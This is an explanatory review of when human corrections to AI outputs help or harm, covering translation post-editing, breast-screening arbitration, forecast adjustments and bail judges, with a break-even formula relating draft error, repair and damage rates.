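# When human edits improve AI outputs and when they make them worse

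## What counts as an edit, and how its value is measured

People now correct much of what AI systems produce. Translators revise machine translations, developers change generated code, radiologists overrule a computer's reading of a scan, and doctors rewrite AI-drafted letters and notes. Companies that build language models also collect such corrections and train new models on them. Corrections often improve the output, but some change nothing that matters, and some replace a right answer with a wrong one.

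A dosage instruction can show all three outcomes. Suppose a German leaflet tells patients to take one tablet twice a day, and not on an empty stomach, and a translation system produces this:

> Take one tablet twice daily, on an empty stomach.

An editor of medication instructions who inserts "not" before "on an empty stomach" fixes a dangerous mistake. Changing "twice daily" to "twice a day" suits the editor's taste but makes no difference to the patient. Shortening a correct dosing instruction to "Take two tablets daily" makes it worse, because some patients will read it as two at once. Real editors also make changes that don't help. Among the corrected machine translations checked for *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak language benchmark, one edit left the quality unchanged and another accidentally repeated a word.

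The *draft* is the model's output before a person changes it. In radiology, it is the AI's reading of a scan or its proposed report. An *edit* is any change a person makes to a draft, including overruling the model's decision. *Post-editing* means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. In *Revision and post-editing*, the European Commission's Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation distinguishes light post-editing, which aims for basic accuracy, from full post-editing, which aims for polished text.

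*Over-editing* is changing material that needed no change, and the "twice a day" edit is a clear example. In a 2017 pilot study of five students post-editing from English into Finnish, Koponen and Salmi found that most of the edits were correct but 34% were unnecessary. Whether an edit is needed is partly a matter of opinion, though. One native speaker picked out 30 of the *skLEP* translations for correction, but the annotators later thought 16 of the 30 were fine without changes.

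In *The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)*, Bodart, Piette and Lefer sort edits with a decision tree. The annotator asks whether the draft had an error at a given spot. If it did, the editor may have fixed it, partly fixed it, replaced it with another error or missed it. If it did not, the edit may add value, make no difference or introduce an error. Missed errors are easy to forget because they don't appear in a record of changes.

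Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, made a count of this kind for 24 machine translations of scientific abstracts from English into French. Specialists in the subject fixed 255 errors, missed 68, replaced 99 correct passages with other correct wording and introduced 33 errors where the draft had been right. A group of translators, linguists and translation students fixed 194 errors, missed 131, replaced 49 correct passages with other correct wording and introduced 26 errors. Each group also tried and failed to fix about 30 more errors. The repair rate, the share of wrong items that the editor puts right, was therefore 72% for the specialists and 54% for the others. The specialists had an advantage because the researchers encouraged them to work on their own papers. The damage rate, the share of right items that the editor makes wrong, can't be calculated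 from this count because it leaves out the correct passages that nobody changed. Both rates are needed to calculate the break-even error rate, the draft error rate below which editing does more harm than good.

### Why editors leave errors in place

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, as when an editor passes on the dosage sentence because it reads fluently. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a formal definition that covers both missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error) and following the machine's bad advice (a commission error). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of prescribing mistakes in an experiment. Correct warnings cut errors by 58.8%, but errors rose by 86.6% when the software gave false warnings or missed a danger.

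*Anchoring* means staying close to a draft because one saw it first. A translator working from the German alone might have written "One tablet in the morning and one in the evening, with food". Starting from the draft, the same translator inserts "not" and keeps the rest. This doesn't require special trust in machines, and a colleague's draft can have the same effect. In their work on radiologists, *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) describe how a person begins from an initial judgement and adjusts it until satisfied. In translation, *Post-editese* (2019) argues that the draft primes the translator and leaves traces in the finished text.

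*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) gives an example that looks like such a footprint. In an English story, a character "had emerged from her book". The Catalan machine draft had her come out of it, and the post-editor changed the verb to "emerged" but kept the construction. A translator working without a draft wrote that she had lifted her head. This is weak evidence, since another translator might have been literal even without a draft.

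### Three comparisons

Whether an edit helped depends on what the result is compared with. Comparing it with the unedited AI draft shows whether the editor improved the draft. Measuring whether the AI helped requires a comparison with work people did alone. Time spent also matters, since saving time may justify a result that is no better.

A study can find a benefit on one comparison and a loss on another. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%, 16 points more than the physicians who could have accepted its output unchanged. Without the model-alone condition, the trial would have shown only that access to the AI made little difference. These physicians consulted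 a model rather than editing a finished draft, but any study of editing that omits the unedited version can miss a loss in the same way.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination fell an average of 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Because that was sometimes the person, the second figure does not exactly measure how edited drafts compare with unedited ones. The pool also includes many kinds of joint work besides editing, and results varied so widely that the averages do not reliably predict the effect on any one task.

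Counting time can also reverse the judgment of whether editing an AI draft is worthwhile. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) had four professional translators put parts of a Margaret Atwood novel into Italian. Translating from scratch took 116 minutes in total and scored 25.5% for creativity. Post-editing GPT-4 drafts took 64 minutes, just over half as long, and scored about the same (26.5%). Post-editing drafts by the older GPT-3.5 took 120 minutes and scored 20.1%, so it was slower than translating from scratch and scored lower.

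### Measuring effort

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of changes that turn the draft into the edited version. Translation researchers mostly use a form called HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate). It counts the words inserted, deleted or replaced, treats moving a phrase as one change, and divides the total by the length of the edited text. For the dosage sentence it gives:

| Edited sentence | Word changes | HTER | Effect |
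|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet twice daily, not on an empty stomach. | 1 | 10% | Fixes a dangerous error |
| Take one tablet twice a day, on an empty stomach. | 2 | 20% | None |
| Take two tablets daily, on an empty stomach. | 3 | 38% | Introduces a dosing error |

The most valuable edit has the lowest edit distance and the harmful one has the highest. Edit distance was designed to estimate effort, and it is a rough measure even of that because it leaves out reading, thinking and looking things up. In the Atwood experiment, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drafts needed about the same amount of change (HTER of 52% and 54%), but one set took nearly twice as long to edit as the other.

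A long list of edits also doesn't prove that the draft was bad, because people make some edits simply because they were asked to correct a text. The post-editors in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) also received a finished human translation, and they changed parts of it, though less than they changed the machine drafts. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters who did not know where a text came from edited more of the human segments than the machine ones in German–Italian, though the gap could be chance.

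### Measuring quality

The standard method for translations is error annotation under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator marks each error and gives it a category, such as accuracy, terminology or style, and a severity. Minder and colleagues assign 0 penalty points to a neutral error, 1 to a minor one, 5 to a major one and 25 to one that makes the content false or unusable. One of their machine translations, of a 147-word source, had 16 minor errors and 5 major ones, for a total of 41 points, or 27.9 per hundred words. Subtracting 27.9 from 100 gives a score of 72.1. The missing "not" in the dosage sentence would probably add 25 penalty points by itself, and "twice daily" would add none.

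*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) adds up the penalties for meaning and fluency separately, which helps to expose edits that make a sentence smoother but wrong. MQM's weak point is its annotators. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) relays advice to use expert translators, three to a text if possible. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of professional annotators of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, so small differences in score over a few texts mean little.

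The choice of measure can determine a study's findings. The French abstracts' annotation scores averaged 61.7 points for the drafts, 87.2 after the specialists' edits and 77.9 after the other group's. Post-editing raised scores by less than one point on COMET, an automatic metric that uses a neural network. The COMET figures cover a larger set of texts, but that hardly explains so wide a gap.

Tests offer a more mechanical way to check edits to code. A test runs software on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Running the same tests before and after an edit shows which faults the developer fixed and which working parts they broke. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a program can pass them all and still be insecure or very hard to maintain.

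When the output is a yes-or-no decision, as in cancer screening, researchers report two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who are flagged, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who are cleared. A radiologist who recalled everyone for further tests would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so neither rate means much without the other.

Breast screening in much of Europe relies on double reading. The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England requires two people to read every mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman. If they disagree, the scan goes to *arbitration*, where a third human reader or a small panel decides. Some services also send scans that both readers want to recall. Arbitrators mostly see scans that a reader has already proposed for recall, so they can cancel needless recalls (raising specificity) but cannot find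 a cancer that both readers missed. The second reader is not always independent of the first. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that in 83,265 Scottish examinations, second readers, who could look up the first opinion, agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* adds that second readers appear to copy some of the recalls they can see, and that a copied recall does not go to arbitration in services that send only disagreements.

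Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system, using past scans from 45,602 women. When a recall by either the human or the AI counted, sensitivity was 65.4% and specificity 88.2%. After human arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 96.8%. Arbitration spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall, but it also cancelled the recall of about 117 who had cancer or would soon develop it. Sensitivity looks low because the study also counted cancers that came to light up to 39 months later. Among cancers that the original screening had found, it was 92.3%. Two human readers with arbitration reached 48.0% and 96.5%, so using AI changed accuracy little, but it reduced reading time by an estimated 40%.

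Edits to prose can't be checked with a test suite or a biopsy, so studies usually ask people to rate the text. The raters must not know which version a person edited, because those who know tend to look for the improvement and give credit for the work or, if they are wary of machines, mark the draft down before reading it. In the study by Gerrits and colleagues, professional translations scored higher for creativity than post-edited ones, but the translators who had produced the texts also marked the errors in them and may have recognised their own sentences. Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. The model they tried marked fewer errors than the professionals did in machine translations and more in human ones, and it counted creative solutions as mistakes.

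### How a model learns from edits

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers give the model an input and a *demonstration*, which is an example of the desired output that a person wrote or approved. They then adjust the model's internal weights to make each token of the demonstration more probable, given the input and the tokens before it. An edited draft can serve as a demonstration, but the procedure doesn't check whether the edits are correct. The model would learn a mistaken edit, such as "two tablets daily", as readily as a correct one, such as adding the missing "not".

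A *preference pair* consists of two outputs for the same input, one of them marked as better. A draft and its edited version naturally form such a pair. In one common method, developers use many pairs to train a second model that scores outputs. They fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the pairs without a scoring model to make the better output more probable relative to the worse one. In both methods, the pairs record which output was marked as better but not why, so a pair made from the "twice a day" edit looks the same as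 one made from a real correction.

It also matters whether the model had the information behind the edit. An editor who inserts "not" based on the German text, which the model also had, makes a *grounded edit*. An editor who adds "for adults only" from the manufacturer's data sheet, which the model never saw, makes an *ungrounded edit*. The addition may be true and useful to the patient, but a model trained on it practices stating things that its input does not support.

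## The conditions under which a correction raises quality

Suppose a model translates 1,000 dosage instructions and gets 200 wrong. An editor corrects half of the wrong ones but introduces errors into 5% of the right ones. That makes 100 corrections and 40 new errors, so 60 more instructions are right than before. Now suppose a better model gets only 50 wrong and the editor's rates stay the same. The editor then corrects 25 instructions and introduces errors into 47 or 48, so the unedited translations would have been safer for patients.

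### The break-even error rate

Call the draft error rate p, the repair rate r and the damage rate f. Wrong drafts make up a share p of the total, so repairs raise accuracy by p·r. Right drafts make up the rest, 1 − p, so damage lowers accuracy by (1 − p)·f. The change in accuracy is

> p·r − (1 − p)·f

Editing helps when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than the break-even error rate, f/(r + f). For the editor above, r is 0.5 and f is 0.05, so the break-even rate is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

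| Draft error rate | Repaired per 1,000 | Damaged per 1,000 | Change in accuracy | Error rate after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 30 | +17 points | 23% |
| 20% | 100 | 40 | +6 points | 14% |
| 9.1% | 45 | 45 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 5% | 25 | 47.5 | −2.25 points | 7.25% |
| 1% | 5 | 49.5 | −4.45 points | 5.45% |

A company could easily miss the point at which editing starts to do harm. When it replaces the model with a 20% error rate with the one with a 5% error rate, the error rate of its edited text halves, so editing still seems to be working. The company would see the harm only by comparing the edited text with the unedited drafts. However good the model becomes, the edited text will have an error rate of at least 5%, because this editor spoils 5% of good drafts.

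When drafts are good, reducing damage helps more than catching more errors. If this editor repaired every error, the break-even rate would fall only to 4.8%, whereas cutting the damage rate to 1% would lower it to 2%. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) applies the same accounting to language models that revise answers, and shows that if 95% of the drafts are right, even repairing every error cannot make up for a damage rate above 1 in 19.

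Both rates combine two steps, noticing a problem and changing the draft. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these steps in its version of the formula for models correcting themselves, but the distinction matters for people too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If every objection had changed the result, the break-even rate would have been about 19%. But the experts often objected without changing their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

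### When errors have different costs

The basic formula gives a repair and a new error equal weight. If repairing an error raises quality by B and introducing one lowers it by D, the break-even rate becomes f·D/(r·B + f·D). Suppose the editor of the dosage instructions fixes dangerous mistakes and introduces only clumsy wording, which does a tenth as much harm. The break-even rate drops from 9% to 1%, and editing is worthwhile even with a very good model. If the new errors are instead ten times as harmful as the ones the editor fixes, the break-even rate rises from 9% to 50%.

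Including the editor's time c for checking each draft makes the break-even error rate (f·D + c)/(r·B + f·D). *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple case in which a full check of a brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. If the check catches every error and does no damage, it saves time overall when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contain an error.

Unequal costs also mean that accuracy can be the wrong measure. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where an algorithm used sales forecasts to order stock. Letting merchants override the forecasts raised profits by an average of 4.92% over full automation, but more accurate forecasts did not always bring higher profits.

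### What the formula leaves out

An editor's repair and damage rates can change with the model, so rates measured on one model's drafts can't establish whether the next model's drafts are worth editing. People tend to miss rare errors, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking highly accurate output can therefore become more expensive as accuracy improves. A lower repair rate would make editing a good model's drafts even less worthwhile than the table suggests. But an editor who trusts the new model may also leave more of its work alone, which would lower the damage rate. If the repair rate fell to 30% and the damage rate to 1%, editing drafts with a 5% error rate would gain about half a point instead of losing two.

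An editor's repair rate also depends on the kinds of errors in the text. Imagine 100 errors, of which 80 are grammatical and 20 change the meaning. An editor who fixes 60% of the grammatical errors and 10% of the others has a repair rate of 50%. If a new model makes no grammatical errors, the same editor's repair rate drops to 10%. With a damage rate of 5%, the break-even error rate then rises from 9% to 33%.

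Finally, the quality of much output is a matter of degree. If a company forecasts sales of 600 units and sells 700, raising the forecast to 650 halves the error. Raising it to 850 moves it in the right direction but increases the error from 100 units to 150. The useful measure for such output is the average change in quality over all edits, and a few very bad edits can outweigh many slightly helpful ones.

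### What gives an editor an advantage

An editor who does more good than harm must have something the model lacked when it produced the draft, such as skill. A translator may know that the German word *nüchtern* means "on an empty stomach" in a medicine leaflet but usually means "sober" elsewhere, while a weak model may not. A skilled editor fixes more errors and introduces fewer, but this advantage shrinks as models improve.

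*Correction and Corruption* shows how much relative skill matters, using two language models and 500 problems. Alone, Llama 3.2 solved 84% of the problems and Mistral solved 35%. When Llama was given Mistral's worked solutions, it fixed 32 of its own 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67%. Mistral's accuracy rose to 85% when it was given Llama's solutions.

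An editor who is less skilled than the model can still make a good correction if they have information the model never received, such as a manufacturer's data sheet. This advantage disappears if the model is given the same document. The extra information also helps only if the editor can tell which parts of it matter.

An editor who uses an outside check, such as running a test on a program or looking up a dose in a pharmacy database, can improve an output without being a better judge than the model. The check can also expose the editor's own mistakes before they reach anyone, so it helps the editor fix more errors and introduce fewer.

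The editor may also know what the user wants. An accurate translation of a leaflet can still be unsuitable for its intended readers, such as parents of small children. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that people who supervise AI agents provide context and preferences as well as fix errors. Here too, a fuller instruction to the model might have made the edit unnecessary.

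### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so they are a reasonable test of people overruling AI. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

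The effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

One of the pooled studies, for example, used the same interface and participant pool for two tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate on both.

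| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The draft error rate was 27% in both cases, so the difference must come from the repair and damage rates. The 17-point gain on the birds means people repaired at least 63% of the AI's errors, and the 4-point loss on the reviews means they spoiled at least 5.5% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which the meta-analysis did not test directly. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

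The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed 0.19 standard deviations better. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

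Most of these experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, confirmed the shortfall (0.35, or 0.20 without the 8 most unusual of the 54 relevant experiments). The earlier analysis had also found that where people were better than the AI, those working with it did much better than those working alone. The update did not find as wide a lead.

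The update also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. An editor who rechecks everything isn't dividing the work. But this finding comes from comparing different experiments, so some other difference between them may explain it. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of them probably tested models well behind today's.

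### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Companies have edited software's sales forecasts for decades, and later sales show whether the edits helped. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software predicted the demand for each product, and planners could change the figure. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, which suggests they were too optimistic.

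Large and small changes probably have different effects because people make them for different reasons. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, write that a large change takes courage because managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they know something important, such as the date of a promotion that isn't recorded in the software. Planners seemed to make many small changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant also told the researchers that people in review meetings changed fewer of the later forecasts as they grew tired.

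A working paper on the same companies, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives the share of changes that went in the right direction:

| | Smaller half of changes | Larger half of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, forecast raised | 55% | 74% |
| Three manufacturers, forecast lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 36% | 61% |
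| Retailer, forecast lowered | 77% | 82% |

Banning small changes to forecasts did not improve accuracy overall in a test on data that had been set aside. When the manufacturers had lowered forecasts, dropping the smaller half of the changes would have increased the average error from 29.8% to 36.0%. A small change in the wrong direction does little damage, and many small changes were right.

Large increases did the most damage. When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, but the average error rose from 29.1% to 39.6% because a few of the new forecasts were far too high. When they lowered a forecast, the average error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%. Most of this pattern would not show up in a simple count of good and bad edits.

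When the retailer's planners increased a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that these planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is usually more than the most likely level of sales. The accuracy measure counted the difference as error, even though it reflected the planners' knowledge of what the company wanted. The planners still called their figures forecasts, so a colleague could easily have mistaken them for predictions of sales.

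Later evidence weakens the idea that planners succeed because they know more than the software. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. The paper found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. Planners at the companies in the earlier study also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because no company kept a useful record of why they had made each change and the software offered no reliable way to see whether past changes had helped.

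The software in that earlier study produced poor drafts by current standards. It used simple methods based on past sales, and at the retailer its forecasts were less accurate than assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's. The formula predicts that the same habits would be less useful with better software. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account by the German logistics university KLU of its own research, reports an analysis of 30 million forecasts from an AI provider and a large European grocery retailer, in which planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average. This fits the prediction, but the businesses and products were different too, so better software may not be the whole explanation.

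Planners may also treat a forecast differently simply because it comes from AI. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that managers made larger changes after a poor forecast from AI than after an equally poor one from a traditional model.

### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges in the United States often see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. They can override its recommendation, and they usually have information about the defendant that the algorithm lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in one large city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

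Measuring whether the overrides helped was difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge who detains more people will also see less misconduct, whether or not the judge is good at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those defendants had stayed in jail, so the researchers used the records of the most lenient judges to estimate how they would have behaved. They could do this because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

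The judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The extra information led most of the less successful judges to make new errors. They put too much weight on details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case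 in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The algorithm was a simple points system, very unlike a current language model, so the study is better evidence about human judgement than about today's AI drafts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence on the best judges suggestive because the sample was small. Ten per cent of the 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify those six reliably, so the court could not have limited overrides to them.

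## Translators correcting machine translation

A post-editor reads the source text and the machine's draft, looks for errors in the draft, decides which to correct and corrects them. A second person may then revise the result.

Editors who read only the draft will miss errors that the source would reveal. For example, "Take one tablet twice daily, on an empty stomach" reads like a normal instruction, so an editor would have to check the German to find the mistake. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Volkart and colleagues in which students largely ignored the source unless they had to read it first.

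What an editor should change depends on what the client ordered. In light post-editing, the editor inserts a missing "not" but leaves clumsy sentences alone if readers will understand them. In full post-editing, the editor rewrites those sentences too, so a change that is part of a full job can be over-editing in a light one. Light post-editing should introduce fewer new errors, because the editor changes fewer correct passages.

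A second reader may not catch errors the first one missed. In the 2021 experiment with English–Czech professionals, reviewers received some raw machine translations as well as post-edited ones. According to Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, the researchers expected the reviewers to change the raw translations much more, but found no significant difference. One of the researchers, Aleš Tamchyna, suspected that the reviewers expected the texts to be correct. Alternatively, the raw translations may have been nearly as good as the edited ones.

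Revisers may also make different kinds of changes from post-editors. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality...?*, describe a literary project in which the post-editor mostly corrected the machine's errors, and the reviser then mostly changed the style and the links between sentences.

### Kinds of edit

Edits to a medicine leaflet could include all of these:

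| Kind of edit | Draft | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Measure your blood sugar when sober. | Measure your blood sugar on an empty stomach. |
| Omission | Take one tablet twice daily, on an empty stomach. | Take one tablet twice daily, not on an empty stomach. |
| Terminology | Swallow the pill whole. (The client's glossary has "tablet".) | Swallow the tablet whole. |
| Consistency | "Side effects" in one section, "adverse reactions" in the next | "Side effects" in both |
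| Register | Don't mix this stuff with alcohol. | Do not drink alcohol while taking this medicine. |
| Preference | Take one tablet twice daily. | Take one tablet twice a day. |

*AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) gives before-and-after figures for some of these kinds. Nunziatini and Speroni tested a system built by their employer, the translation company Welocalize, in which a language model corrected Google Translate drafts using the client's style guides and approved past translations. Sixty professional translators marked the errors in edited and unedited versions in ten target languages, without knowing which was which.

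Judging by the error counts, editing removed about 42% of terminology errors. Accuracy errors (which include mistranslations and omissions) and fluency errors each fell by about 17%, and style errors fell by 18%. Design errors, such as broken formatting, more than quadrupled, though from a very low level. The translators ranked the edited version first 57% of the time and the unedited version first 44% of the time (ties were allowed).

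Terminology probably improved most because the editing model had access to approved translations and Google Translate did not. When the same model translated the texts from scratch with the same materials, it made about 36% fewer terminology errors than Google Translate, so most of the gain in terminology seems to come from the extra information rather than from editing. Translating from scratch did not reduce accuracy errors, so the model did better on accuracy when it had a draft to correct.

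### Consistency and register in long documents

An editor who sees one sentence at a time can't tell whether its terms and tone match the rest of the document. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether seeing the whole document helps a language model edit English–Korean translations. Korean verb endings show how polite the speaker is being, so the right ending often depends on who is talking to whom.

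In one example, the English source was "What did you plan on using this time?" Without the document, the model wrote a polite question about what the other person had planned to do, but with it, the model wrote a casual question about what they had planned to use, which matched the source and the conversation.

Such successes were not common enough to make a clear difference. Three professional translators ranked five versions of 886 segments, each roughly a sentence or short paragraph. The editing model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old.

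| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| AI edit, whole document visible | 2.22 |
| AI edit, single segment visible | 2.39 |
| Human post-edit | 2.58 |
| Human reference translation | 3.32 |
| Machine draft | 4.49 |

Differences smaller than 0.19 could be chance, so giving the model the whole document did not reliably help, even though it processed about 55 times as much text. The extra context sometimes did harm. One model, given the headline "A final push for female equality", added two sentences' worth of material about the World Bank from elsewhere in the article.

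The AI edits clearly improved on the machine draft. They also appear to beat human post-editing, but the human post-edits, which came with the dataset, were probably not made from that draft. They differed from it by 75% on a measure of edit distance, almost as much as the human reference translation (76%), which was not based on the draft. An editor who had started from the draft would almost certainly have kept more of it.

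The human editors more likely started from the reference translation. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) describes data of this kind, in which post-editors revised human translations and left some unchanged. If the editors did start from the reference, the ranking shows that a second person improved a human translation (from 3.32 to 2.58) and doesn't measure how well people edit machine drafts.

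### Counting good and bad edits

Scourneau and De Faria Pires counted the changes students made to two French machine translations of the same English text, a 594-word newspaper editorial about the European Union. GPT-5 produced both drafts. One prompt asked only for a translation, and the other also asked for varied wording and natural French. The first draft translated "A paradigm shift is needed" almost word for word, while the second used "Un véritable changement de cap s'impose", roughly "A real change of course is essential".

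Twelve master's students, all native French speakers, each did a full post-edit of one of two drafts, six students per draft. Two professional translators agreed on the errors in each draft, then classified every edit under the MTPEAS scheme. The table gives the average per student across both annotators. The rows don't add up exactly because the annotators counted some edits differently.

| | Literal draft | Idiomatic draft |
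|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Errors fixed | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Errors partly fixed or changed without success | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Errors missed | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Correct passages improved | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Correct passages changed to no effect | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| New errors | 5.5 | 3.3 |

Of the changes, 45% improved the text, about 25% made no difference, and 15% introduced an error. The two annotators did not always agree. One called 37 of the edits to the literal draft unnecessary, and the other called 57.

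The students fixed 31% of the errors in the literal draft but only 15% of those in the idiomatic one. For example, the editorial mentioned a war that had "horrified European populations". The idiomatic draft said the war had deeply shocked public opinion, which reads well but drops "European". Three of the six students did not put it back.

Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that fluent wording hid the errors, or that students grew less alert when there was less to change. The remaining errors may also have been harder to find, because the second prompt produced a draft with fewer errors and the missing ones could have been the obvious ones. With six students in each group, the groups may also have differed in skill or effort.

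On the idiomatic draft, the students introduced nearly as many errors as they fixed. Their edited texts still had fewer errors than those based on the literal draft, about 22 per student compared with about 27, including new ones. The idiomatic draft had 24 errors before any editing, so a client would have gained more by changing the prompt than by paying these students to edit the literal draft. However, the annotators considered some errors in the idiomatic draft more serious, which a simple count doesn't reflect.

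These students had taken only a month of post-editing classes, and experienced editors can do much better. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the specialists who corrected French scientific abstracts fixed 72% of the errors.

### Who the editor thinks wrote the draft

Editors may work differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine produced the draft. Li and Daems asked 16 master's students in China to correct English translations of two short Chinese passages, one from a news text and one from a literary essay. Each student received a machine translation of one passage and a human translation of the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers matched the versions so that each contained eight errors with the same total severity.

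Each student's score was the number of errors they fixed minus the number they introduced, divided by the number in the draft, with serious errors counting double. A score of 1 means the student fixed every error and introduced none, and a score of 0 means no net improvement.

| | Machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| News text | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Literary text | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Only the difference for the literary text was statistically significant. The machine translation of that text had twice as many accuracy errors as the human translation, and those errors may be easier to spot.

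The students also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each translation. Of the eight who corrected the human news translation, the four who thought it was by a person averaged 0.20, and the four who thought it was by a machine averaged 0.04. Of the eight who corrected the machine's news translation, only one thought it was by a person. That student scored 0.29, and the others averaged 0.20. For the literary machine translation, the guess made almost no difference.

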